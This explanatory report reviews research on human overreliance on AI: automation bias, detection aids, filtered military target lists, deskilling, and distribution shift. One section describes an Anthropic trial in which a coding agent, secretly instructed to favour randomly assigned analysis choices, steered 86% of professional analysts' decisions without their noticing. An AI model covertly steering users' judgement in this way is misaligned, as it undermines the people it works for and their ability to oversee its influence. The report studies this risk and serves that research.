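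The doctor is still much better off with the system, since 50 letters picked at random would contain only one urgent letter on average. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports a large gain of this kind from a Microsoft trial in which security analysts checked emails that users had flagged as phishing. With an AI agent that prioritised the queue and explained its verdicts, analysts correctly identified up to 6.5 times as many phishing emails per minute as a control group, and the accuracy of their verdicts improved by 77%. Both the prioritisation and the explanations helped make the analysts more efficient.

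Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent. Any good ranking also raises the number of phishing emails found per minute, even if analysts judge each email no better than before, because they start with the most likely cases. The count doesn't measure how many phishing emails remain at the bottom of the queue.

### False marks and missing marks

People using an automated aid can make errors of commission, by accepting a wrong suggestion, and errors of omission, by missing something the system didn't flag. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports both in a simulated flight task. People with a very reliable but imperfect aid sometimes followed it when fully reliable instruments contradicted it, and they missed events when the aid gave no prompt. People without the aid did better at monitoring.

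Computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on medical images, can lead to both errors. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), a pilot study, used 120 chest X-rays with a single nodule or mass and 60 without. The researchers set the software's boxes to a sensitivity and specificity of 80%. At those rates, about 24 of the 120 abnormal images have no box on the lesion, which could cause errors of omission, and about 12 of the 60 others have a false box, which could cause errors of commission.

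Radiologists also miss disease without software. *Discrimination of Radiologists' Experience Level Using Eye-Tracking Technology and Machine Learning* cites an estimate that they make errors on 33% of abnormal chest exams, mostly because of how they inspect the image rather than a lack of medical knowledge. They may look at the diseased area without recognising the disease, or never look at it. The software's boxes could make the second error more common if radiologists search less carefully outside them. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance in lung cancer*, a review of eye-tracking research, found that covering more of an image was strongly associated with correctly detecting nodules, though this may only be because better radiologists search more widely.

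People are also bad at noticing that their search was incomplete. *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* describes research in which people looked at a scene for three seconds and then did no better than chance at marking where they had looked. As the title indicates, giving people simple feedback about their eye movements didn't help.

In *When and why might a computer-aided detection (CAD) system interfere with visual search?*, Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) tested whether a computer's marks on an image narrow people's search. They tracked the eyes of 47 people without medical training who looked for targets in noisy images. Some had a simulated aid that marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the distractors. In the first experiment, where the marks showed where a target might be, people with the aid performed better overall but missed unmarked targets more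 often than people without the aid missed similar targets. In the second, where the marks helped people identify objects instead of finding them, the aid neither improved performance nor clearly increased the misses. In both experiments, people with the aid examined less of the image.

An overall gain can therefore hide a loss on some cases. Suppose people find 60% of targets when the software marks none. When it marks three quarters of the targets, they find 90% of the marked ones but only 40% of the rest. They now find 77.5% overall, but they are less likely than before to find a tumour the software missed. Radiologists are trained to search systematically, so the loss in a clinic could be smaller than among these novices.

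### A target list that reaches a commander already filtered

A person who receives only the results of a filter can't look at what it removed, whereas a radiologist can still look at the unmarked parts of an X-ray. Rosen and Anderson-Samways illustrate this with an imagined military operation in *AI Decision Support Systems*. The example is an argument about how such systems could shape decisions and doesn't measure how commanders behave.

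In one example, intelligence analysts ask an AI system to find and prioritise targets. The system combines intercepted enemy communications, satellite images of concealed vehicles and social media posts by nearby civilians. It produces a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the harm to civilians. A targeting analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. When new intelligence suggests the target is about to move, the analyst asks for options that use only forces already in the area. The system offers a weapon with a larger blast radius, along with a new estimate of civilian harm. The commander and a military lawyer then weigh the risk to civilians against the risk that the target escapes.

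The commander still has a choice, and some of the information needed to make it, but the system has already settled which sites count as possible targets, how to rank them and which weapons to suggest. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that these systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". The analyst has asked only for ways to strike, and perhaps nobody has suggested watching the site for another day or raised the possibility that the vehicles don't belong to the enemy.

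In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer, distinguishes the triage trap from automation bias. A commander with automation bias sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. In the triage trap, the commander never sees the alternatives. As an example of automation bias, Talbert cites the Patriot missile crews who in 2003 trusted automated threat classifications over contradictory human observations, which contributed to the shooting down of two friendly aircraft. The crews could see the contradictory information but failed to weigh it properly.

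Talbert contrasts this with a training exercise in which an AI system monitored a hotel's cameras. A role-player slipped out of a side exit in a simple disguise with his head lowered, and the system gave that camera feed low priority. After another sensor suggested that he had left, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised him by his walk. The analyst could correct the omission only because there was a second source of information and the footage still existed. Telling a commander to be more sceptical wouldn't bring back an alternative that the system had discarded. Talbert therefore wants military doctrine to specify when systems must show competing hypotheses, alternative targets or uncertainty, even if this takes more time.

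Commanders without AI also choose from what their staff show them, so filtering alone is not an objection to these systems. An AI filter is worse only if it leaves out more important information or makes omissions harder to trace. Talbert's examples don't settle whether AI filters do either. They are one exercise, a historical case that Talbert classifies as a different problem, and contested reporting about Lavender, an Israeli targeting system.

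### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

A randomized trial provides firmer evidence that choices made early in a piece of work can settle its conclusion. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the trial, which tested the common assumption that experts still make the important decisions when they hand work to an AI agent. The underlying paper, *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, covers 50 professional analysts who used the coding agent Claude Code to study data from a fictional farming cooperative.

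About 40% of the cooperative's members had signed up for a farm advisory service. The analysts had to estimate its effect and recommend whether to extend it to all farms or discontinue it. The board wanted a productivity gain of about 3–4% but had not defined productivity. Each analyst had to choose between defensible methods four times, and each choice could change the estimated gain by several percentage points.

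For every analyst and every choice, a virtual coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told it to make the best honest case for that option, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the evidence clearly contradicted it. The analysts followed the agent's assigned preference 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026) gives the rate for each choice:

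| Choice | Options | Followed the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield relative to operating costs | 92% |
| Weighting | Every farm equally, or by production | 90% |
| Comparison | Changes over time in enrolled and other farms, or levels after statistical adjustment | 82% |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms, or the full membership | 81% |

Some analysts would have chosen the agent's option anyway, so the 86% overstates its influence. Herdağdelen and colleagues therefore compared how often analysts chose an option when the agent favoured it with how often they chose it when the agent favoured the alternative. The difference was 72 percentage points, which is consistent with the 86%. If the coin flip determined 72% of choices and the remaining 28% matched it half the time by chance, then 72 + 14 = 86% of choices would match.

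The agent stated its preference first in 77% of the choices, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), and many analysts probably had no opinion of their own at that point. Having an opinion offered limited protection. In the 38 instances where an analyst had already expressed a preference, they switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% when it agreed. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the material and writing a plan, then accepted the agent's changes to two of the choices. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) adds that experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI didn't reliably reduce the agent's influence, though a trial with 50 people could easily miss a moderate difference.

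None of the analysts suspected that the agent's preferences had been assigned. Afterwards, 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated its arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. They may still have remembered where the arguments came from, because they recalled most of their choices accurately and were asked why they had preferred one option to the other, which they could answer without naming a source. Their confidence didn't indicate the agent's influence either. Analysts who followed the agent on all four choices reported an average confidence of 71 out of 100, compared with 73 for the others.

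The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it opposed this, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. But in an exploratory analysis, the agent's preferences on the four earlier choices alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or discontinue the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The agent's preferences were set at random, so chance largely determined the conclusion, yet a reviewer who checked only the code and the arithmetic could find nothing wrong with the analysis.

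None of the methods was wrong, so the analysts overrelied on the agent only if they delegated choices that called for their own judgement. The trial also doesn't isolate the effect of leaving options out, since the agent openly argued for its preference. But it rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose differently, and for 39% of the choices the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

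KIberblick summarises several limits that Herdağdelen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers instructed the agent to take sides, used a single task with synthetic data, and recruited people who knew the methods but not the subject. Almost a third of the participants had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

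When the researchers ran the agent without assigned preferences, it still picked the same five options (the four methods and the recommendation) in 91% of runs, so it may have preferences of its own. If many teams use the same model, their studies could agree because the model tends to choose the same methods, and readers could mistake that agreement for independent confirmation.

Working without AI might not be better. 新智元 reports that six of the 11 analysts who chose not to use the agent made serious errors, compared with three of the 50 who used it. The 11 also took a median of 90 minutes instead of 65. Because they chose to work without AI, they may have differed from the others in skill or motivation, so the comparison doesn't establish how much the agent helped.

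### Evidence for and against, without a recommendation

Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could present the strongest case for each option, or ask for the user's view first. The first suggestion resembles "evaluative AI", which Miller (2023) proposed in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* as an alternative to systems that recommend an answer and then justify it. The person decides which hypothesis to examine, and the system provides evidence for and against it. A doctor might ask for the evidence for and against a diagnosis of melanoma, then do the same for a harmless mole.

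*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that does this for images of skin lesions. It uses the weight of evidence, a measure of how strongly a feature supports a hypothesis, commonly defined as:

Weight of evidence = ln(probability of the feature if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the feature if it is false)

Suppose a feature appears in 60% of melanomas and 20% of other lesions. Its presence has a weight of ln(60 ÷ 20), or about 1.1, in favour of melanoma, and its absence has a weight of ln(40 ÷ 80), or about −0.7. These weights don't account for how common melanoma is. If only 1% of the lesions are melanomas, finding the feature raises the probability to only about 3%, so a doctor who looked at the weights alone could badly overestimate the risk.

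*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) compared this approach with ordinary recommendations and with explanations alone in an experiment. People who saw evidence for and against each hypothesis made better decisions than either of the other groups, in about the same time as the recommendation group. They also relied less on wrong advice than the recommendation group, and underrelied less than the explanation-only group. But recommendations also performed well on underreliance, so the new approach was not better on every measure.

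The experiment measured the quality of decisions by the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability someone gives an answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a wrong answer a probability of 90% scores 0.81, while someone who gives it 60% scores 0.36. People can therefore improve their score by being less confident when they are wrong, even if they choose the same answer. The lower confidence is useful if it leads them to order another test, but makes no difference if they must act immediately.

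In a second experiment, however, *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement in decisions, and participants made little use of the evidence. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that weighing evidence takes more mental effort and that decision-makers may prefer simple recommendations, which may partly explain the result. Evaluative AI is promising, but with mixed results from two experiments, it is not an established remedy.

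Under Miller's proposal, the system also still chooses what is relevant. It can filter out unlikely options and suggest new hypotheses, and it selects the evidence that people see. A rare disease could be missing from the list, just as it could from a ranking. The advantage is that a doctor who thinks of the disease can ask about it anyway. But the doctor must know enough to think of it, and long use of AI may erode that knowledge.

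## Does long use of AI weaken a person's own judgement?

Several randomised experiments show that people who use AI while learning a task can end up less able to do it alone. The evidence that experienced people lose skills they already had is much weaker. The result of the best-known study, of doctors in Poland, has other possible explanations, and a later trial in Norway found no lasting loss.

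In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating a process can make the human operator's job harder. The operator gets less practice because the machine does the routine work, but must still step in when the machine fails, which tends to happen in the most difficult situations. For example, suppose a doctor used to read 1,000 scans a year, 50 of them hard. If an AI system handled the other 950, the doctor would lose the routine cases that teach doctors what a normal scan looks like. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that people who supervise AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human involvement, now face the same problem.

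### Lost, never learned, or not used

Suppose a radiologist misses a fracture on a day when the AI is down. If they used to spot such fractures easily, they may have lost the skill, which is deskilling in the strict sense. If they trained with the AI, they may never have acquired the skill. Or they may still have it but have looked at the image only as briefly as they do when the AI is running.

People who have lost a skill need practice, and people who never learned it need teaching, but people who have stopped making an effort may only need a reason to start again. Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment suggests that lack of effort can be a large part of the problem, since participants rejected about twice as much faulty advice when they had a bonus and immediate feedback.

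Researchers need different comparisons to tell whether people have lost a skill, never learned it, or merely stopped using it. To show loss, or deskilling, they have to test the same people unaided before and after a period with AI, and ideally follow a similar group without AI alongside them. To show that people failed to learn, they can compare beginners who practised with and without AI. If people have merely stopped using a skill, their performance should recover soon after the AI is removed or the stakes rise.

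### Fewer adenomas in Poland, no clear change in Norway

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. In late 2021, the centres introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before and after the software arrived. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

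The study is observational, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. The biggest change was that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists, and diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the heavier workload may have left doctors tired or short of time. But the extra examinations partly replaced screening ones that the study didn't count, so the total workload may have risen by much less.

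A change in the patients is harder to rule out. The later patients were slightly younger and included more men. Men have adenomas more often, so that difference should have raised the detection rate. After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before. But they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study lacks data on withdrawal time, which is how long doctors take to inspect the bowel while pulling the camera out. Withdrawal time can strongly affect how many adenomas they find.

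In examinations with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was also below the 28.4% they had found before they had any AI. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, in which case the loss of skill was smaller than it seems, or absent. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the doctors had become worse and the software made up for only part of the decline. If so, they add, earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already suffered. The data fit both explanations, and the difference could also be due to chance.

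*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists a further objection: neither adenomas per colonoscopy nor advanced adenomas fell significantly. This is a weak argument against deskilling. Adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about a fifth, roughly the same proportion as the main result. Advanced adenomas were so rare that the data can't rule out a drop of almost half.

Even if AI did cause the decline, the doctors may not have lost any ability. Osmani doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues explain their finding similarly. They suppose that doctors who constantly work with AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it.

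If the cause is a change of habit, any weakening of judgement should fade once the AI is gone. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

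| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from where it had started. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may have been temporary. They note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped.

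The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out deskilling, though. Its results for the experienced doctors are compatible with a drop of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one. Those doctors got no measurable benefit from the software, so they may not have relied on it much. The trial had no group that worked without AI throughout, so ordinary improvement over the months could have hidden a loss, especially among the less experienced. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviewed research on AI and doctors' reasoning and concluded that the evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting such harms are.

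### Forgotten routines and "intuition rust"

A clearer example of lost skill comes from software that wasn't AI. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, describes a 2018 study on accountants by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues. The accountants had used an automated accounting system for more than a decade, and when they lost it, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks that they now needed to do. This is a case study of one group, but the accountants had gone years without practice, which is a much stronger test than three months of using AI on some days.

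*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) reports a year-long study of cancer specialists as their hospital system introduced AI for planning radiation treatment. The 42 participants included doctors, physicists, administrators and dosimetrists (who plan how to aim radiation at a tumour). The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops, and in 52 sessions participants thought aloud as they worked.

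Planning became 15% faster and the plans became slightly better. But a senior doctor told the researchers "My intuition is rusting", and reported sensing less often that something was off in a plan. Ehsan and colleagues call this gradual dulling of expert judgement "intuition rust". They also saw it in how people worked. One dosimetrist who normally drew up three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's plan. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower and less skilled at planning by hand.

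The study is good evidence of how the work changed, but weak evidence of how much skill people lost. Its only test of unaided planning was an informal exercise in which a couple of dosimetrists made a plan from scratch and took longer than they used to. The study had no comparison group, and people who say they have become slow may partly be comparing themselves with the software. Drawing up fewer alternatives means less practice, but it isn't in itself a loss of skill. Some staff saved their full attention for hard cases. One senior doctor ignored the AI's plan for a patient with unusual anatomy, and others occasionally made a plan without AI to stay in practice.

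Surveys are even weaker evidence. In 2025, Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers about their use of generative AI and found that those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. The survey recorded what people said about their thinking and didn't test their ability. The link could also arise because people trust AI more and think less when a task is easy.

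### Learning with the answer at hand

The evidence is stronger for people who are still learning, because researchers can randomly assign who gets AI. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school practised mathematics in three groups. One had only textbooks and notes. Another also had a chatbot based on GPT-4 that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had a tutor based on the same model, instructed to give hints instead of answers.

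*Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) describes four 90-minute sessions, each with a normal lesson, then practice, then an exam without aids on very similar problems. During practice, students with the chatbot scored 48% higher than the textbook group, and those with the tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the tutor group did about as well as the textbook group, but the chatbot group scored 17% lower. These are relative differences, so a 17% reduction would turn a score of 60 into about 50.

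Most students with the chatbot asked for the answer, which it got right only 51% of the time, so they often copied wrong solutions and might have learned wrong methods. The tutor had the correct solutions in its instructions, so the trial can't separate the effect of giving hints from the effect of being right. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics. That would remove one source of harm, but it would also make copying more successful during practice and more tempting.

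The students with the chatbot believed they had learned as much as the others, and those with the tutor overestimated how well they had done. This is another reason to be careful with studies that ask people whether AI has affected their skills. The trial also provides little evidence about long use, since the exam came right after the practice.

Adults who already know a field can also fail to learn something new when they use AI. Lenharo describes a randomised trial by researchers at Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task with access to instructions and web search. Half were also prompted to use an AI assistant. In a quiz on what they had learned, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group did especially badly on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill they would need to check an AI's work. But the engineers didn't become worse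 at anything they could already do.

### What happens when the AI is withdrawn

Bauer, Nofer and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Discontinuing Machine Learning Decision Support*, designed an experiment to follow this kind of learning over time. They asked 291 people in Britain to choose repeatedly between a risky and a safe investment, using tips from four fictitious experts. The first expert was right 80% of the time when the economy was good and 50% when it was bad, and these rates were reversed for the second. Participants didn't know the rates but could work them out, because they learned the correct choice after every decision.

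The experiment had 12 blocks of five decisions. For the first six blocks, about half the participants saw predictions from a machine learning model that was right about 85% of the time. The researchers then withdrew the predictions without warning.

| | Blocks 1–6 | Blocks 7–12 |
|---|---|---|
| Never had the model | 60.2% correct | 65.1% correct |
| Had the model in blocks 1–6 | 71.7% correct | 61.9% correct |

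People who never had the model improved with practice. Those who had it and then lost it did 3.2 percentage points worse than that group, although both groups had seen the same kind of tips and received the same feedback. While they had the model, they overrode it less and less, including when it was wrong. Their scores therefore rose because they followed the model more often, not because they understood the tips better.

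The people who had the model for half the time had still learned something. In their first block without it, they chose correctly 61.3% of the time, compared with 55.6% for the other group in its first block. The gap between the groups also shrank over the last six blocks, to about one percentage point by the end. This fits the idea that people had not yet acquired the skill but could do so once they had to. Over the whole experiment, they chose correctly more often than the other group, 66.8% of the time against 62.7%. An organisation may reasonably accept some loss of learning if unaided judgement is rarely needed and people can catch up safely, but it may not want to if the first few decisions without AI concern patients.

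Bauer and colleagues also found that people who saw the model get its first prediction wrong overrode it more often than others did, and later did better without it (65.4% correct against 61.4%). They infer that awareness of the model's errors protects learning. This is plausible, but only about 18 people saw the early failure, and the result was weakly significant.

### When people keep what they learned with AI

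Using AI can also build skill. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes research by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond on 5,172 customer support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during live chats. Agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and the newer and less skilled ones gained the most. During outages, agents who had worked with the assistant kept some of their gains. Less experienced agents also began to communicate more like the best ones. The outages are weaker evidence than a randomised trial, and the results come from a single firm, but they are evidence against the idea that AI always erodes skill.

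AI help can also improve learning in mathematics. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people in which those who received help written by ChatGPT had learning gains of 17%, compared with under 2% for those without help. So an explanation written by AI is not harmful in itself.

The outcomes most likely depended on whether people still did the thinking that the task was meant to train. The students with the guided tutor had to attempt the problems, and those who asked the chatbot for answers mostly didn't. Tsipursky suggests that support agents learned because they revised the suggested replies, saw how customers reacted and then handled the next case. But feedback alone doesn't seem to be enough. Participants in the investment experiment received feedback after every decision and still learned less, because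 they could use the model to choose well without interpreting the tips.

The effect may also depend on what the AI shows. A support agent who sees a well-written reply to an angry customer can imitate it next time. A prediction that the market will be high, or a box around a polyp, gives the answer but not the way to find it. This would help explain why the less experienced Norwegian doctors improved so much with AI but showed no significant improvement after losing it.

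Beginners can learn the most from good examples, but they are also harmed most if AI replaces their practice. Ehsan and colleagues found that veterans seemed to know when to distrust the planning system, while less experienced staff sometimes trusted it too much, even in complex cases. A hospital that measures only its senior doctors could therefore conclude that AI does no harm, and discover the problem only when less experienced doctors replace them.

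AI's effect on judgement may depend on working conditions. University of Bath's *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully* (2026) describes a theory by Dirk Lindebaum and colleagues about practical wisdom, the judgement managers develop through experience and contact with people. They argue that managers under heavy time pressure will use AI as a shortcut and gradually lose this judgement, while those who must justify their decisions will notice what the AI can't explain and strengthen their judgement by working it out themselves. This prediction isn't based on measurements of managers' decisions. Accountability could also weaken judgement if people, like the radiologists in the mock trials, are blamed less when they agree with the AI.

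No study has yet compared these conditions directly. The mathematics trial comes closest, but it varied both the kind of help and its accuracy.

### A weaker judge is a worse checker

Deskilling matters for overreliance because people use their own judgement to detect an AI's mistakes. In the earlier example of 100 yes/no cases, the person got 70 right alone, the AI got 80 right alone, and together they got 81 right.

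Now suppose the person's own accuracy drops to 60%, while they respond to disagreements exactly as before:

- Both are right in 48 cases.
- Only the AI is right in 32, and the person accepts 24 of these corrections.
- Only the person is right in 12, and keeps 6 of these answers.
- Neither is right in 8.

Together, the person and the AI now get 48 + 24 + 6 = 78 cases right, two fewer than the AI alone. A person who has lost this much skill would do better to follow the AI every time, but would then get even less practice and catch none of its errors. An employer who looks only at results with AI may not notice the drop from 81 to 78, although the person's unaided accuracy has fallen by ten points.

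Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents are already weakening the judgement of the people who supervise them. These supervisors have to approve many steps quickly, which gives them little chance to practise the skills they need to judge those steps. The researchers also warn of a feedback loop. Developers train models on human feedback, so if weakened supervisors approve bad work, future models could learn to produce more of it. Their position paper doesn't measure how often this happens.

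Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, asked software developers at Microsoft what AI let them do that they couldn't do before, and analysed 331 answers. About 37% described work that had previously been out of reach, and some developers reported learning new skills. But the researchers warn that developers could become "hollow orchestrators" who approve work they can no longer judge. The survey can't show how common either outcome is, because it asked only about new abilities, fewer than one in ten of the invited developers responded, and nobody tested the developers' abilities.

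Checking an answer doesn't always require the skill to produce it. The law students reviewing debt cases could check the AI's conclusions against quotations. A doctor looking at an unmarked scan has nothing to compare it with, and must be able to see the tumour unaided.

Bauer and colleagues note that human skill also matters for keeping AI working. When conditions change and a model fails, people have to make decisions without it until there is enough new data to retrain it. An organisation whose staff never learned to decide alone would then lack both a reliable model and the experts it needs to repair the failed one.

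## What happens to reliance when the data change?

An AI system can become less accurate, even if nobody alters it, when the cases it is given start to differ from those it was trained on. Researchers call this change distribution shift. It can turn appropriate reliance into overreliance, because people who learned to trust the system on the earlier cases may keep following its advice on the new ones, where it is wrong more often.

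A model learns how inputs (*x*), such as a patient's symptoms, relate to an answer (*y*), such as a diagnosis. Two forms of shift are especially common:

- In covariate shift, the mix of inputs *P*(*x*) changes, but the same inputs still point to the same answers, so *P*(*y*|*x*) stays as it was. A hospital might use a model on children when the model has learned only from adults. The model can fail because it had no data from which to learn what symptoms mean at that age.
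- In a change of base rates, some answers become more or less common, so *P*(*y*) changes. von Felten and colleagues give the example of a screening tool that learned from patients during an outbreak of dengue fever and later diagnoses dengue too often.

A system may also receive an input that fits none of its categories, such as a photo of a squirrel when it was trained to classify only cats and dogs.

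### A drop that is hard to notice

Suppose an AI is right in 90% of familiar cases and 55% of unfamiliar ones, while a person working alone is right in 70% of both. If 10% of the cases are unfamiliar, always following the AI gives 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 55 = 86.5% accuracy. If the unfamiliar share rises to 50%, always following the AI gives 72.5%, while a person who followed it on familiar cases and used their own judgement on the rest would get 80%.

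Before the shift, telling the two kinds of case apart would have raised accuracy by only 1.5 points, from 86.5% to 88%, so the person had little reason to learn the difference. After the shift, it raises accuracy by 7.5 points if the person can still do the task. If long use of AI has lowered their own accuracy to 55%, stepping in does not improve the result.

The person may not notice that anything has changed. Over 20 decisions, the expected number of errors from always following the AI rises from 2.7 to 5.5, and chance variation can easily mask a difference of that size. Someone who became suspicious after six errors in 20 decisions would miss the change about 52% of the time, and would become suspicious about 4% of the time when nothing had changed. These figures assume that the person learns of every error, but a doctor, for example, may never hear what happened to a patient.

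Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people who get no feedback on an AI's performance judge it by how often it agrees with them on cases where they feel sure of the answer. Those are probably often familiar cases, on which the AI also does well, so agreement on them is weak evidence of how well it does on unfamiliar ones.

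Publishing the AI's accuracy doesn't solve this. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) reports that people's trust depends on both the model's stated accuracy and the accuracy they observe. But developers usually measure stated accuracy on data similar to the model's training data. He, Bharos and Gadiraju point out in *To Err Is AI!* (2024) that this makes it an unreliable guide to how the model will perform on data from other sources.

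### Why the model can stay confident

A confidence score would help if it dropped along with the model's accuracy, but the shift that causes the errors can also make the score wrong. Many yes/no classifiers calculate a score *s* from a weighted sum of a case's features and convert it into a confidence:

Confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*s*))

A score of 1 gives a confidence of 73%, and a score of 5 gives more than 99%. Unusual cases can have extreme feature values, which lead to extreme scores, so the model may be most confident on the kinds of cases it has the least data about.

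Inputs outside the model's categories cause a related problem. *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria* (Harris, Capiola and colleagues, 2025) explains that ordinary classifiers work as if their training data had included every possible category. They can label a squirrel a cat with high confidence because they have no option for "none of these".

A change in base rates can make a model's confidence misleading even if the model distinguishes patients with a disease from those without it as well as before. Suppose a model raises an alarm for 80% of patients with dengue and 10% of those without it. If half of all patients have dengue, the model raises 40 correct alarms and 5 false ones per 100 patients, so 89% of its alarms are correct. If only 5% have dengue, it raises 4 correct alarms and 9.5 false ones, so only 30% are correct, even if the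 model's reported confidence is still 89%.

Developers can reduce this problem by updating the model's uncertainty estimates as results come in. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) tested methods that give a set of possible answers meant to include the right one at a chosen rate. After the data changed, a fixed method drifted away from that rate and did not recover, while a method that kept updating stayed close to it. But updating requires knowing the right answers, which in medicine may take months to arrive.

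### Younger defendants and shorter biographies

The first studies of reliance on AI under distribution shift used small classifiers. Chiang and Yin's *You'd Better Stop!* (2021) examined reliance under covariate shift. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, pointed out that most experiments had tested AI under the best possible conditions. In those experiments, researchers usually split one dataset at random into training and test cases, so the two were similar.

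Liu and colleagues split their data by age or text length instead. Two tasks were to predict whether a criminal defendant would violate the terms of pretrial release and whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. For these, they trained simple models on defendants aged at least 25 or 26 and treated younger ones as unfamiliar. The third task was to identify which of five professions a person had from a short online biography. For this, they trained a model on biographies of at least 281 characters and treated shorter ones as unfamiliar.

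Each task had 1,296 participants, recruited online, who judged 10 familiar and 10 unfamiliar cases each. The researchers divided them into six groups of 216. One group worked without any AI help, two saw the AI's predictions only during training, and three also saw them during the test. The accuracy of people without help and of the AI alone was as follows:

| Task | People, familiar | AI, familiar | People, unfamiliar | AI, unfamiliar |
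|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial violations | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Professions | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

The AI got worse on unfamiliar cases in every task, but ignoring it would have helped little or not at all. In the two tasks about defendants, people also got worse and ended up about as accurate as the AI. In the profession task, people improved, but the AI was still 8 points more accurate. The earlier example, in which the person stays at 70% while the AI falls to 55%, is therefore a favourable case for human oversight.

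People with AI help did not clearly outperform the AI alone in any of the tasks. On familiar cases, they did worse than the AI in every task. On unfamiliar cases, they roughly matched it in the tasks about defendants but still did worse in the profession task. The gap was generally smaller on unfamiliar cases, but that could be simply because the AI was less accurate on them.

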